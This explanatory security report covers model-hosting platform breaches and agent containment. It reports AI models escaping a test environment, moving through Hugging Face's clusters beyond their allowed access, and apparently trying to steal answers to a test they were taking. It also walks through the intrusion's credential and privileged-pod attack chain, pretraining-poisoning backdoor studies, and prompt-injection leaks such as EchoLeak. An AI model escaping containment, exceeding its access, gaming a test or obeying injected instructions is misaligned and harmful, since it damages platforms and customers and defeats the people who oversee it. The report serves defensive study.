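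*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* questions the claim itself, arguing that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. This objection is serious because Anthropic serves its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Anthropic's own list of controls therefore describes only part of the protection, though the objection does not show that any of those companies has weak security.

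After Anthropic said that its production safeguards would have prevented the July incidents, Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, replied in a letter that nobody outside the company could judge this while it withheld the logs. The bandwidth limits would be easier to check without revealing secrets. An outside tester could try to move a dummy file as large as a model out of the protected environment, and Anthropic could publish how much got out before anyone noticed.

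## Security tests and breaches of shared model platforms

A shared model platform runs strangers' code when it runs its customers' models. An attacker can open an account and upload a hostile model, so the platform's safety depends on what that model can reach while running. Wiz, the security company that found Microsoft's overly broad storage link, tested what an uploaded model could reach on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and published the results in 2024. In July 2026 intruders got into Hugging Face's production systems, and the company published an unusually detailed account of how its own permissions had helped them.

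### Credentials and images within a model's reach

Hugging Face let users try out models through a shared service, the Inference API. Wiz's researchers took an ordinary language model in pickle format, added code that runs when the model is loaded, and uploaded it as a private model. Hugging Face put warnings on pickle files that its scanners flagged as dangerous, but the service still ran them because many people still used the format.

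The code ran in a Kubernetes pod on AWS. From there the researchers could reach the metadata service and obtain the credentials of the node, the machine running the pod. A node has its own identity in the cluster because it has to start pods and give them their secrets, the passwords and keys that Kubernetes stores for programs. With the node's identity, the researchers could list every pod in the cluster and read secrets. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have used these secrets to reach other customers' private models.

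None of the steps described in Wiz's summary exploited the kernel, although the summary mentions container escape. The code obtained credentials by requesting them from the metadata service at a local address. Blocking pods' access to that service, as Wiz recommended, would have prevented this, but a stricter system-call filter or a microVM would not have.

Wiz found another weakness in Spaces, which hosts customers' applications. Applications ran in a restrictive environment, but the step that built them into container images had more access. From that step, the researchers could read and overwrite every image in an internal registry that also served other customers. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application without access to that customer's account. A build needs permission only to add one image under its own customer's name. Wiz advised companies to require authentication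 even on internal registries.

Hugging Face replied that it had fixed all the issues and further separated the areas where models run. It chose to keep supporting pickle files, with scans and warnings. By then it was using Wiz's products, so both companies had some interest in presenting the episode as a success.

### Customers' code beside the platform's own programs

On Replicate, customers upload a container with the model inside, so running their code is part of the service. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes two controls that worked. The researchers' container was not privileged, so they could not easily escape to the host machine, and it had no Kubernetes token, so they could not use the cluster's control interface.

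The network was less well protected. Containers in the same pod share a network namespace, and Replicate ran one of its own programs in the customer's pod. That program had an authenticated, unencrypted connection to the queue that carried customers' requests and the models' answers. The customer's container ran as root with permission to read and forge network traffic, so the researchers could send commands over that connection without knowing the password.

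They tested this on a request from their own second account. They received the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer. An attacker could have done the same to any customer. Dropping the network capabilities, as in the digit classifier's minimal configuration, would have prevented this attack even though the containers shared a network. If that control failed, a queue credential restricted to one customer's requests would have limited the damage. Replicate fixed the problem soon after Wiz reported it in January 2024.

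SAP, a business software company, placed stricter limits on customers' code in AI Core, its service for training and running models. A proxy in the customer's pod filtered its traffic, so the pod could reach very little of the network. An admission controller, which checks a new pod's settings before Kubernetes starts it, prevented the customer's container from running as root.

But Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that the controller allowed two other settings. One let the customer's container see the proxy's processes and obtain a token for the system that manages the proxies. The other let the container run under the proxy's own user account, which the network rules exempted from filtering.

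Once past the filter, the researchers found several internal services that trusted anyone who could reach them:

- A logging service revealed AWS credentials for its log storage.
- Six shared file stores required no login. Two of those that the researchers opened held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer.
- A server for installing software also required no login. Read access to it revealed keys to SAP's container registry and its Artifactory server. Write access let the researchers start a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

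With those rights, the researchers retrieved the cloud credentials that their own account had stored in the service. Starting from one uploaded workload, an attacker could have retrieved other customers' credentials and used them to enter those customers' AWS accounts or databases, which SAP did not run.

Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP made its first fix on 16 February. Wiz bypassed that fix within two weeks, and SAP finished the repairs on 15 May, 111 days after the first report. SecurityWeek counts five flaws. SAP confirmed that nobody had compromised customer data, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

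| Service | What held | What failed | Other customers' data within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Inference API | No control that Wiz describes | Pods could get the node's credentials and read secrets | Private models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | Restrictions on running applications | Builds could overwrite a shared image registry | Application images |
| Replicate | No Kubernetes token, no privileged mode | The container shared a network with a program connected to the common queue | Prompts and answers |
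| SAP AI Core | The ban on running as root | The admission controller missed two settings, and internal services required no login | Code, training data and cloud credentials |

Virtual machines alone would have changed little in these cases. Kata, for example, puts a whole pod in one virtual machine, so Replicate's two containers would still have shared a network. A platform open to the public must also remove the credentials and network routes that let a model bypass its virtual machine.

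### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July that intruders had entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the intruders were OpenAI models that had left an isolated test environment. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

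The timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), a post on the blog trackr.live, the intruders spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. The blog drafts its posts with AI and has a person review them, and it separates Hugging Face's statements from its own inferences fairly carefully.

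The intruders began with a worker, a program that converts uploaded datasets. Each dataset comes with a configuration that describes how to load it. The worker checked remote addresses in the configuration against an allowlist. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, notes that this check stopped early attempts to reach the metadata service. But the worker did not restrict which local files a configuration could name, so a hostile dataset could expose the worker's own files. Another flaw let part of the configuration run as code.

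The first flaw alone exposed the worker's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which included cloud keys and a database password. Like a pickle file, the configuration looked like data but could do much more than describe a dataset.

### The grants that carried the intruders onward

After gaining access to the worker, the intruders relied mostly on existing credentials and permissions. The last column of the table lists the narrower grant that would have blocked each step.

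| What the intruders used | What they gained | Narrower grant |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived credentials in the worker's environment | Read access to an internal database | No credentials in the process that reads strangers' files |
| The metadata service | The node's identity in the cluster | No access to the service from pods |
| A storage driver's right to create pods across the cluster | Root on one node, then on others | No right to create pods |
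| One secret holding 136 keys | A network key and an administrator credential, among others | A separate secret for each program |
| A reusable network key | 181 devices on the internal network | A key that admits one device |
| An administrator credential shared between clusters | Control of two clusters within a second | A limited credential for each cluster |
| A signing key stored in a secret | Valid identity tokens on demand | A signing service that never releases the key |

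#### The worker and the node

The worker, which needed to read a dataset and write a converted copy, had a database password with no expiry date. The intruders used the password to read an internal database, though Hugging Face found no changes there and no sign of bulk copying, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026). As with an inference server, a separate fetcher could have kept credentials away from the process that parsed the file.

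The intruders got the node's identity from the metadata service and used it to request 24-hour tokens for a storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods. Kubernetes allows such requests because nodes have to supply tokens to the pods they run. A newer Kubernetes control limits which services a node's requested tokens can be used with, but not whose tokens the node can request, so trackr.live doubts that it would have refused this request. The company would have done better to block access to the metadata service beforehand or give the storage driver fewer rights.

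#### The storage driver

The storage driver's role let it create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission rule blocked privileged pods or pods that mount the host's files. At 19:53 UTC on 11 July, the intruders used the driver's rights to start a pod with full access to its machine, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They then spread to eleven nodes using pods that replaced themselves when deleted.

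Removing permission to create pods from the role would have blocked this step. If the driver has to start helper pods, an administrator can restrict it to creating them in one area of the cluster and have the admission controller reject privileged pods. Storage drivers often run as privileged pods themselves and may need an exception, but exempting everything the driver's account creates would have let the intruders' pod through.

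#### 136 keys in one secret

Kubernetes controls access to a secret as a whole, so an account that needs one key in a secret can read every key in it. Between 20:23 and 21:32, the intruders read a secret that held 136 keys. Delinea reports that Hugging Face traces everything the intruders did later that day and the next day to their reading of this secret.

Hugging Face could have split the keys into 136 separate secrets and let each program read only its own. With root on a node, the intruders would still have obtained every secret in use by the pods there, but not the rest. Splitting the keys would not have stopped an account that could read all secrets, so the company would also have had to limit that permission. The intruders finished reading the combined secret more than an hour before they used the shared administrator credential, so they did not need that credential to read it.

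Encryption protects stored secrets from someone who steals the disk, but it would not have helped here. As trackr.live explains, Kubernetes decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it.

#### The network key and the shared administrator

One of the 136 keys was for Tailscale, whose software connects a company's machines into a private network. Tailscale says the intruders enrolled 181 devices with that key and did not exploit any flaw in its software. The key was reusable, whereas a single-use key would have admitted only one device. It also carried a label for automated builds, so the new devices could reach the internal networks where builds run. Tailscale recommends replacing such keys with short-lived credentials.

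The intruders used another key to access an internal connector, a service that links to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had used the same connector credential on several clusters and put the connector's account in a Kubernetes group with unlimited rights. Kubernetes never denies this group's requests, so editing roles could not have restricted the credential. Hugging Face concluded, in a passage Delinea quotes, that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". At 22:43 the intruders gained administrator rights over two clusters within a second, then reached most of the others that accepted the credential.

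With a different credential for each cluster, a single stolen credential would have exposed only one cluster. The connector's account should also have had only the permissions the connector used, because an administrator credential is dangerous even on one cluster.

#### The signing key

Hugging Face's services accept identity tokens that carry a valid digital signature. The intruders found the private signing key among the secrets and issued tokens to themselves. Hugging Face saw them use these tokens only to read their own private datasets, but the key could have given them much more access. Unlike a stolen token, which expires, the key lets anyone who has it keep making new tokens until every service stops accepting tokens signed with it.

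Cloud providers offer services that sign data without releasing the key. trackr.live warns that this is not enough if the program that issues tokens can have anything signed, because an intruder who took over that program could then get any token signed. The signing service should sit behind a small program that checks whom each token is for, which service will accept it and how long it lasts. This makes issuing tokens slower and dependent on another service, but the tradeoff is reasonable because the key can be used to impersonate users.

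Restricting each token to one service still helps if a token is stolen, but it does little if the signing key is stolen, because the thief can then sign new tokens for any service.

### What limited the harm

Hugging Face says the intruders opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest that they contained solutions to hacking tests. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer records the intruders read were operational data about search queries. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and its checks found no altered container images or packages.

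Some permissions worked as intended. Delinea lists these refusals from the timeline:

- The node's cloud role denied every attempt to change cloud resources. The intruders had made those attempts in a test mode that only reports whether the change would be allowed.
- Access rules denied 84 operations on the company's credential store and cluster keys.
- The main production database of the Hugging Face Hub was unreachable, because it accepted connections only over a private link from approved addresses.

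The intruders also obtained a token for an integration with GitHub, where Hugging Face keeps its code. The token let them write to a small number of internal repositories, and they proposed a change aimed at the company's software build system. A policy on build scripts prevented malicious changes from running. Hugging Face later found no unauthorised commits or changes to its build procedures, according to noze.

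The build policy worked much like separating upload from promotion on a model registry. The intruders could write to the code, but they needed another permission to run it in production. If the integration's account had been able to approve and run its own changes, the damage could have spread to everyone who installs Hugging Face's software.

The intruders' goal also limited the harm. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the answers to a test the models were taking. An intruder who wanted to sabotage models or sell private data could have done more harm in those two and a half days, so the small amount of customer data involved is weak evidence that the remaining controls would have protected everything else.

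The finding that nobody altered public models comes from Hugging Face, the company that was breached. It hired outside forensic specialists, but noze pointed out after the timeline appeared that nobody had independently confirmed the finding yet. Customers who had recorded the fingerprints of approved models before July could check new downloads against them without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

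### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion and linked the separate signals into one attack, but it gave the alert too low a priority to page the on-call team. In a passage that Delinea quotes, the company admits that it lost "precious time in the response" as a result. noze says the monitoring failed to link the signals, which contradicts both that passage and Hugging Face's original disclosure.

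The intruders gained control of two clusters late on a Saturday evening, and their last recorded action was 39.5 hours later, on Monday afternoon. The time saved by paging the team would have depended on when the alert appeared and how quickly the team could have cut off access. Even a fast response would have come too late to prevent the first takeovers, because the intruders went from root on one node to administrator rights over two clusters in under three hours.

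The access rules denied those 84 operations automatically, without any help from the monitoring system. But they could not remove the intruders from the clusters already taken over. Hugging Face's staff had to notice the attack and cut off the intruders' access, so the company needed monitoring as well as access rules.

### Repairs and their cost

Hugging Face closed both flaws in the dataset worker, rebuilt the nodes the intruders had taken over, and introduced stricter admission rules. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes on any day of the week. According to the later timeline, pods can no longer reach the metadata service, whatever they run. The company shut down the shared connector to rebuild it, moved more programs to short-lived identities, and promised tighter checks on where credentials can be used from.

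It also replaced credentials throughout its infrastructure, even on clusters the intruders had never accessed, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch. Delinea considers replacing the credentials the largest cost of the incident, though it gives no figures. Its explanation is plausible. When many systems share a credential, investigators have trouble proving which systems an intruder did not reach, so the company has to replace the credentials on all of them. With narrower credentials, it could replace fewer and be more confident that the rest were safe.

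Replacing a stolen signing key may not stop forged tokens from working immediately. Services often keep a copy of the public key they use to check signatures, and according to trackr.live, each service may keep accepting forged tokens until it refreshes that copy or the tokens expire. A company should know the refresh and expiry times before an incident, because they determine how long a stolen key remains useful.

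### Disagreements about the main cause

Commentators agree on most facts but emphasise different causes. Delinea, which sells credential management software, divides the intrusion into twelve steps and says that ten were credential reads, but it labels only four as reads. Its list also omits the privileged pod, which the intruders created by using a permission rather than by reading a credential. Better credential storage would have helped in several places, but it would not have corrected the storage driver's role.

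trackr.live gives a more accurate description, that nearly every step after the worker used either a credential that the systems accepted or a permission that somebody had already granted. It regards the storage driver's role as the costliest of the over-broad permissions. Hugging Face puts more weight on the secret with 136 keys. Both mattered, and the order of events suggests starting with the role, since the intruders took over the node before they read the secret.

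Delinea and trackr.live also disagree about how much the intruders' speed mattered. Delinea argues that each weakness was ordinary and that the hard part was finding a sequence that worked. An automated attacker can try thousands of combinations without a break. Only 271 of the actions in the timeline, or about 1.5%, belonged to the phases in which the intruders moved through the internal systems, and many of the rest were failed attempts or preparation. trackr.live thinks speed mattered less, because a person with the connector's credential could have taken over the same clusters in a morning.

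An attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to find a forgotten permission, so an administrator can no longer assume that an obscure one is safe. But repeating a request does not make a correctly configured system allow it. Narrowing permissions therefore still helps against a fast attacker, provided that the administrator also looks for other routes to the same systems.

### Wiz's advice two years later

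Several of the weaknesses in 2026 resembled those that Wiz had reported in 2024.

| Wiz's finding or advice in 2024 | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop pods from reaching the metadata service | A data-processing pod reached it and obtained the node's credentials |
| Secrets in a shared cluster can lead to other systems | One secret led to the internal network and other clusters |
| Protect internal services with logins, even on a private network (from the SAP research) | A temporary client could get a list of every cluster behind the connector |
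| Run untrusted models in a sandbox | The intruders entered through a dataset, on a production worker |
| Restrict access to internal image registries | Hugging Face found no altered images |

The metadata service is the clearest example of a repeated weakness. Wiz had obtained a node's identity from a Hugging Face pod and recommended a setting to prevent it, and Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues. It may have fixed this one only for the services that run models. Its 2024 reply describes separating "the areas in which models are used", and after the 2026 intrusion it extended the block to all workloads. Or somebody may have set up the data-processing cluster later, with the old default. Either way, one part of the company had a weakness that Wiz had already demonstrated in another, much as Google's predictable bucket names appeared in a second Vertex AI tool.

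The shared administrator credential and the signing key were not among the weaknesses Wiz described at Hugging Face, so following its advice would not have removed every weakness. Blocking the dataset worker's access to the metadata service would still have cut off the intruders' route to the node. They would have kept the credentials in the worker's environment, though, and might have found another route.

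In January 2024, SAP's admission controller had gaps but still refused dangerous settings such as running as root, whereas the Hugging Face cluster had no rule against privileged pods in July 2026. Hugging Face had strengthened isolation where it expected hostile models, but its dataset worker also read files that strangers could supply. A platform should apply the same restrictions to every program that opens customers' files.

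## Harm a compromised model can do through permitted access

Most of the permissions that helped the intruders at Hugging Face were broader than the programs needed, so the company could narrow them without breaking anything. Other dangerous access is harder to remove because the program needs it to work. For example, an assistant that sorts a mailbox has to read the mailbox, even if it runs on a server with no internet connection and no unnecessary credentials.

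### The containment argument

The case for least privilege and sandboxing rests on a short argument:

1. A compromised model can do harm only through access that it has.
2. An operator can cut that access to what the model's task needs.
3. Therefore, the operator can cut the possible harm to what the task allows.

The first premise is true only if "access" includes influence over the people and programs that act on the model's output. A model with no tools can still do harm if somebody follows its advice. The second premise is an ideal, since permissions are usually coarser than tasks, and the default permissions of cloud agents are often much too broad. But suppose an operator achieves it. Let N(t) be the access that task t needs, and H(A) the worst harm that an attacker could do with access A. Then:

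worst remaining harm = H(N(t))

The conclusion holds, but the remaining harm, H(N(t)), can be large. A compromised digit classifier can do little more than output wrong digits, while a compromised program that pays invoices can pay the wrong people. This harm is the same whether the attacker used a hostile file, a backdoor or a hijacking. A stronger sandbox can't reduce it, because blocking all payments, for example, would also block the task of paying invoices. To reduce it, the operator has to change the task or check what the model does with its access.

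### A backdoored coding model

Suppose a company runs a coding model in a sandbox with no credentials, no outbound connections and no way to escape. The model receives a developer's request and returns code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives an example of what a backdoor could do here. A trigger phrase in the code's documentation makes the model write a program that does not check security certificates, so the program cannot tell a real server from an impostor. The program otherwise works, so it will probably pass ordinary tests.

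A developer adds code that the model wrote to a product, where the code runs outside the sandbox with the product's permissions. The model only answered a request, as it was meant to. In the blast-radius graph, the model has a "can change" edge to every program that includes code it wrote.

*Poison with Style* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the style of the developer's own code, so an attacker may not need to insert a trigger into the request.

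Developers often fail to notice insecure suggestions. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) found that developers who used a poisoned coding tool were more likely to use insecure code, whatever their security expertise. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) also found that many people accepted vulnerable code. The attacker in that study worked through a compromised browser or account instead of the model's weights, but a developer reading the code would still have to spot the flaw.

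Even careful review can miss many planted flaws. If 200 developers each accept 20 suggestions a day and one suggestion in 1,000 contains a planted flaw, four flaws a day reach the reviewers. Reviewers who catch 90% of them would miss about 100 over 250 working days.

### How few poisoned samples plant a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor without modifying the model's file by adding poisoned samples to its training data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from huge collections of public text, and anyone can publish text that might be included.

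In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

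The backdoor was harmless and only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

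Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful backdoor in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer adapts a model with a smaller dataset. They trained models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But poisoning fine-tuning data usually requires access to a company's suppliers or staff, whereas pretraining data comes largely from the public web.

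Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later addressed part of this question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program.

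The backdoor survived the clean training. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's program at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. The average success rate on a single try could have been as low as 8%, which is still high for an agent that handles many requests. The trigger was a company's name in a file path, so a user could activate the backdoor by accident. The 92.7% figure fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters instead.

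The 0.1% rate took about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues also did a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, and the backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests. They did not test the more effective trigger with so few documents. The 250-document result therefore shows that poisoning can work with few documents, but not that 250 would plant a dangerous backdoor in an agent.

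Ordinary testing would probably miss such a backdoor, because the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones and almost never ran the attacker's program without the trigger. Inspecting training examples one at a time may not help either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned fine-tuning examples that failed to plant a backdoor on their own could plant one when mixed with clean examples of the same task.

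Hu and colleagues recommend defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor, including least privilege and human confirmation of risky actions. These suit their agent, which does harm through a command that a program can block, but help less with the coding model, which does harm through the text it returns. Hu and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into code would survive in the same way.

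### A hijacked mailbox assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new messages, searches old ones for context and sends replies. Suppose it runs in a perfect sandbox whose only opening is the mail service. If a stranger emails the assistant instructions and it follows them, it can find a confidential contract in the mailbox and send it to the stranger, using only the access its owner gave it.

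*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their users.

Taking away a model's ability to send email helps, but data can leave in other ways. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, could read its user's emails and files but could not send email by itself. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that let a single outside email make Copilot leak what its user could read. The program that displayed Copilot's answers loaded images automatically, and a request for an image could carry data out. An allowlist restricted where images could come from, but one approved Microsoft service forwarded requests to other sites. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and knew of no attacks on customers.

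Similar flaws have continued to appear. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one in ChatGPT's research tool, which could leak a user's Gmail messages by visiting a web page. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected the leak. In June 2026, The Next Web reported a flaw that let an attacker search a victim's mailbox through Copilot after the victim clicked one link. Microsoft has fixed that flaw and another from August, which is recorded in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

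### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler on a computer that many customers shared.

The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the administrators let it write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

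Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its home directory and the customer, and could not specify which one it was using. His remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging file. A customer without permission to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

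*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an exact definition for agents. If R is the set of permitted pairs of an account and a resource, an agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource such that:

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

For example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee cannot open the salary database, but the agent can, so it answers.

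The mailbox assistant does not quite fit this definition, because its user is allowed to read the mailbox. The stranger who wrote the email is the one without permission. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers this case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Language models are especially prone to the confused deputy problem because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, whereas Hardy's compiler could distinguish a file name from a command. The NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, calls the models "inherently confusable".

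A 2026 breach at Instagram involved an AI-assisted support tool that Meta had allowed to send password-reset links to people locked out of their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) explains that the system did not properly check whether the address a person gave belonged to the account. Strangers could therefore receive reset links for other people's accounts. The breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026).

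Meta says the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code. If so, a model that was harder to trick would not have solved the problem. The code that sent the link should have compared the two addresses regardless of the model's output.

### Limits on how a model uses its tools

Tying the agent's permissions to the requesting user would prevent the salary leak, because the database would reject a query made with the employee's permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises companies to verify whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential does not show which actions somebody has authorised. But Copilot's access already matched its user's, and that access was enough for a damaging leak.

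Separate read and write tools let an operator give an agent only the access its current task needs. For example, an assistant that summarises email doesn't need a tool for sending it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as standing authority, and recommends granting risky tools only when a task requires them.

An agent that needs a risky tool also needs a check on each use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding permission at the time of each call, based on who requested the task and what they delegated. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three restricted which tools an agent could use, but none checked by default whether the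 values in a call were authorised, so an agent with permission to issue refunds could choose the recipient.

Mellafe Zuvic built a gate that checks each call against a list of approved values and a spending limit, which the operator sets and the model cannot change. The gate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that learned from each refusal. It works equally well against hijacked and backdoored models because its checks do not depend on why a model made the call. It does not check ordinary text, so a compromised agent could still send false bank details to an approved customer.

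The operator can require a person's approval for irreversible actions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that the approval request describe the action's actual effect, such as the recipients and attachment of an email. The program that carries out the action should write this description, since a compromised model could describe a harmful email as harmless.

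Programs and people should treat a model's output as untrusted input. A program that displays answers should not load images from addresses the model supplies. A company should review and scan generated code as it would a stranger's contribution, and run it with narrow permissions.

| Limit | Salary request | Hijacked mailbox assistant | Backdoored coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions tied to the user | Stops the leak | Little help, since the user can read the mail | No help |
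| Separate read and write tools | No help, since reading is the harm | Stops it sending email | No help |
| Check on each call | Stops the leak if the check covers the user's rights | Stops email to unapproved recipients | No help with the code it returns |
| Human approval | Helps only if reading needs approval | Helps if the user reads the request carefully | Helps if a reviewer spots the flaw |
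| Output treated as untrusted | No help | Stops leaks through images | Main protection |

### The cost in speed and usefulness

Each of these limits leaves people with some of the work they use agents to avoid. Meta's rule, as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), is that an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. Email-Bot needs all three, so its operator may have to give one up. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that removing a property limits what the agent can do, and that asking for approval shifts the burden to users, who handle it badly.

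The Instagram case shows why companies accept the risk. A blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) says that recovering a locked account could take weeks and Meta introduced the assistant to speed this up. Checking the address against the one on file would not inconvenience most users. But someone who has lost access to their old email would fail the check and need a slower way to prove their identity.

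Automatic checks are fast, and approvals can be rare. Suppose an assistant reads 150 emails a day and sends 20 replies. At ten seconds each, approving the replies takes just over three minutes. Approving every email it reads would take another 25 minutes, and the user would soon stop looking at the requests. Mellafe Zuvic's gate refused none of ten harmless calls, but ten calls are too few to rule out a refusal rate as high as 25%.

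An operator can also divide the work between sessions. One session could read a stranger's email and draft a reply without access to the rest of the mailbox. Another could search the whole mailbox for the user but be unable to send anything. A hijacked reply could then reveal only the conversation it belongs to. The assistant could not use old messages in a reply unless the user added them, which would be a minor loss for most people but a significant one for some.

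Coding agents are harder to restrict because they may run thousands of commands on one task, and having a person approve each one would take away the benefit of using an agent. The agent can instead work freely on a disposable copy of the project and ask for approval once, before the result reaches production. The reviewer then has a large change to read and can easily miss a subtle flaw. Automatic scanning and narrow permissions for the finished program reduce the damage, but this remains the weakest part of the defense.

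Some tasks may need untrusted input, private data and immediate, irreversible action all at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.
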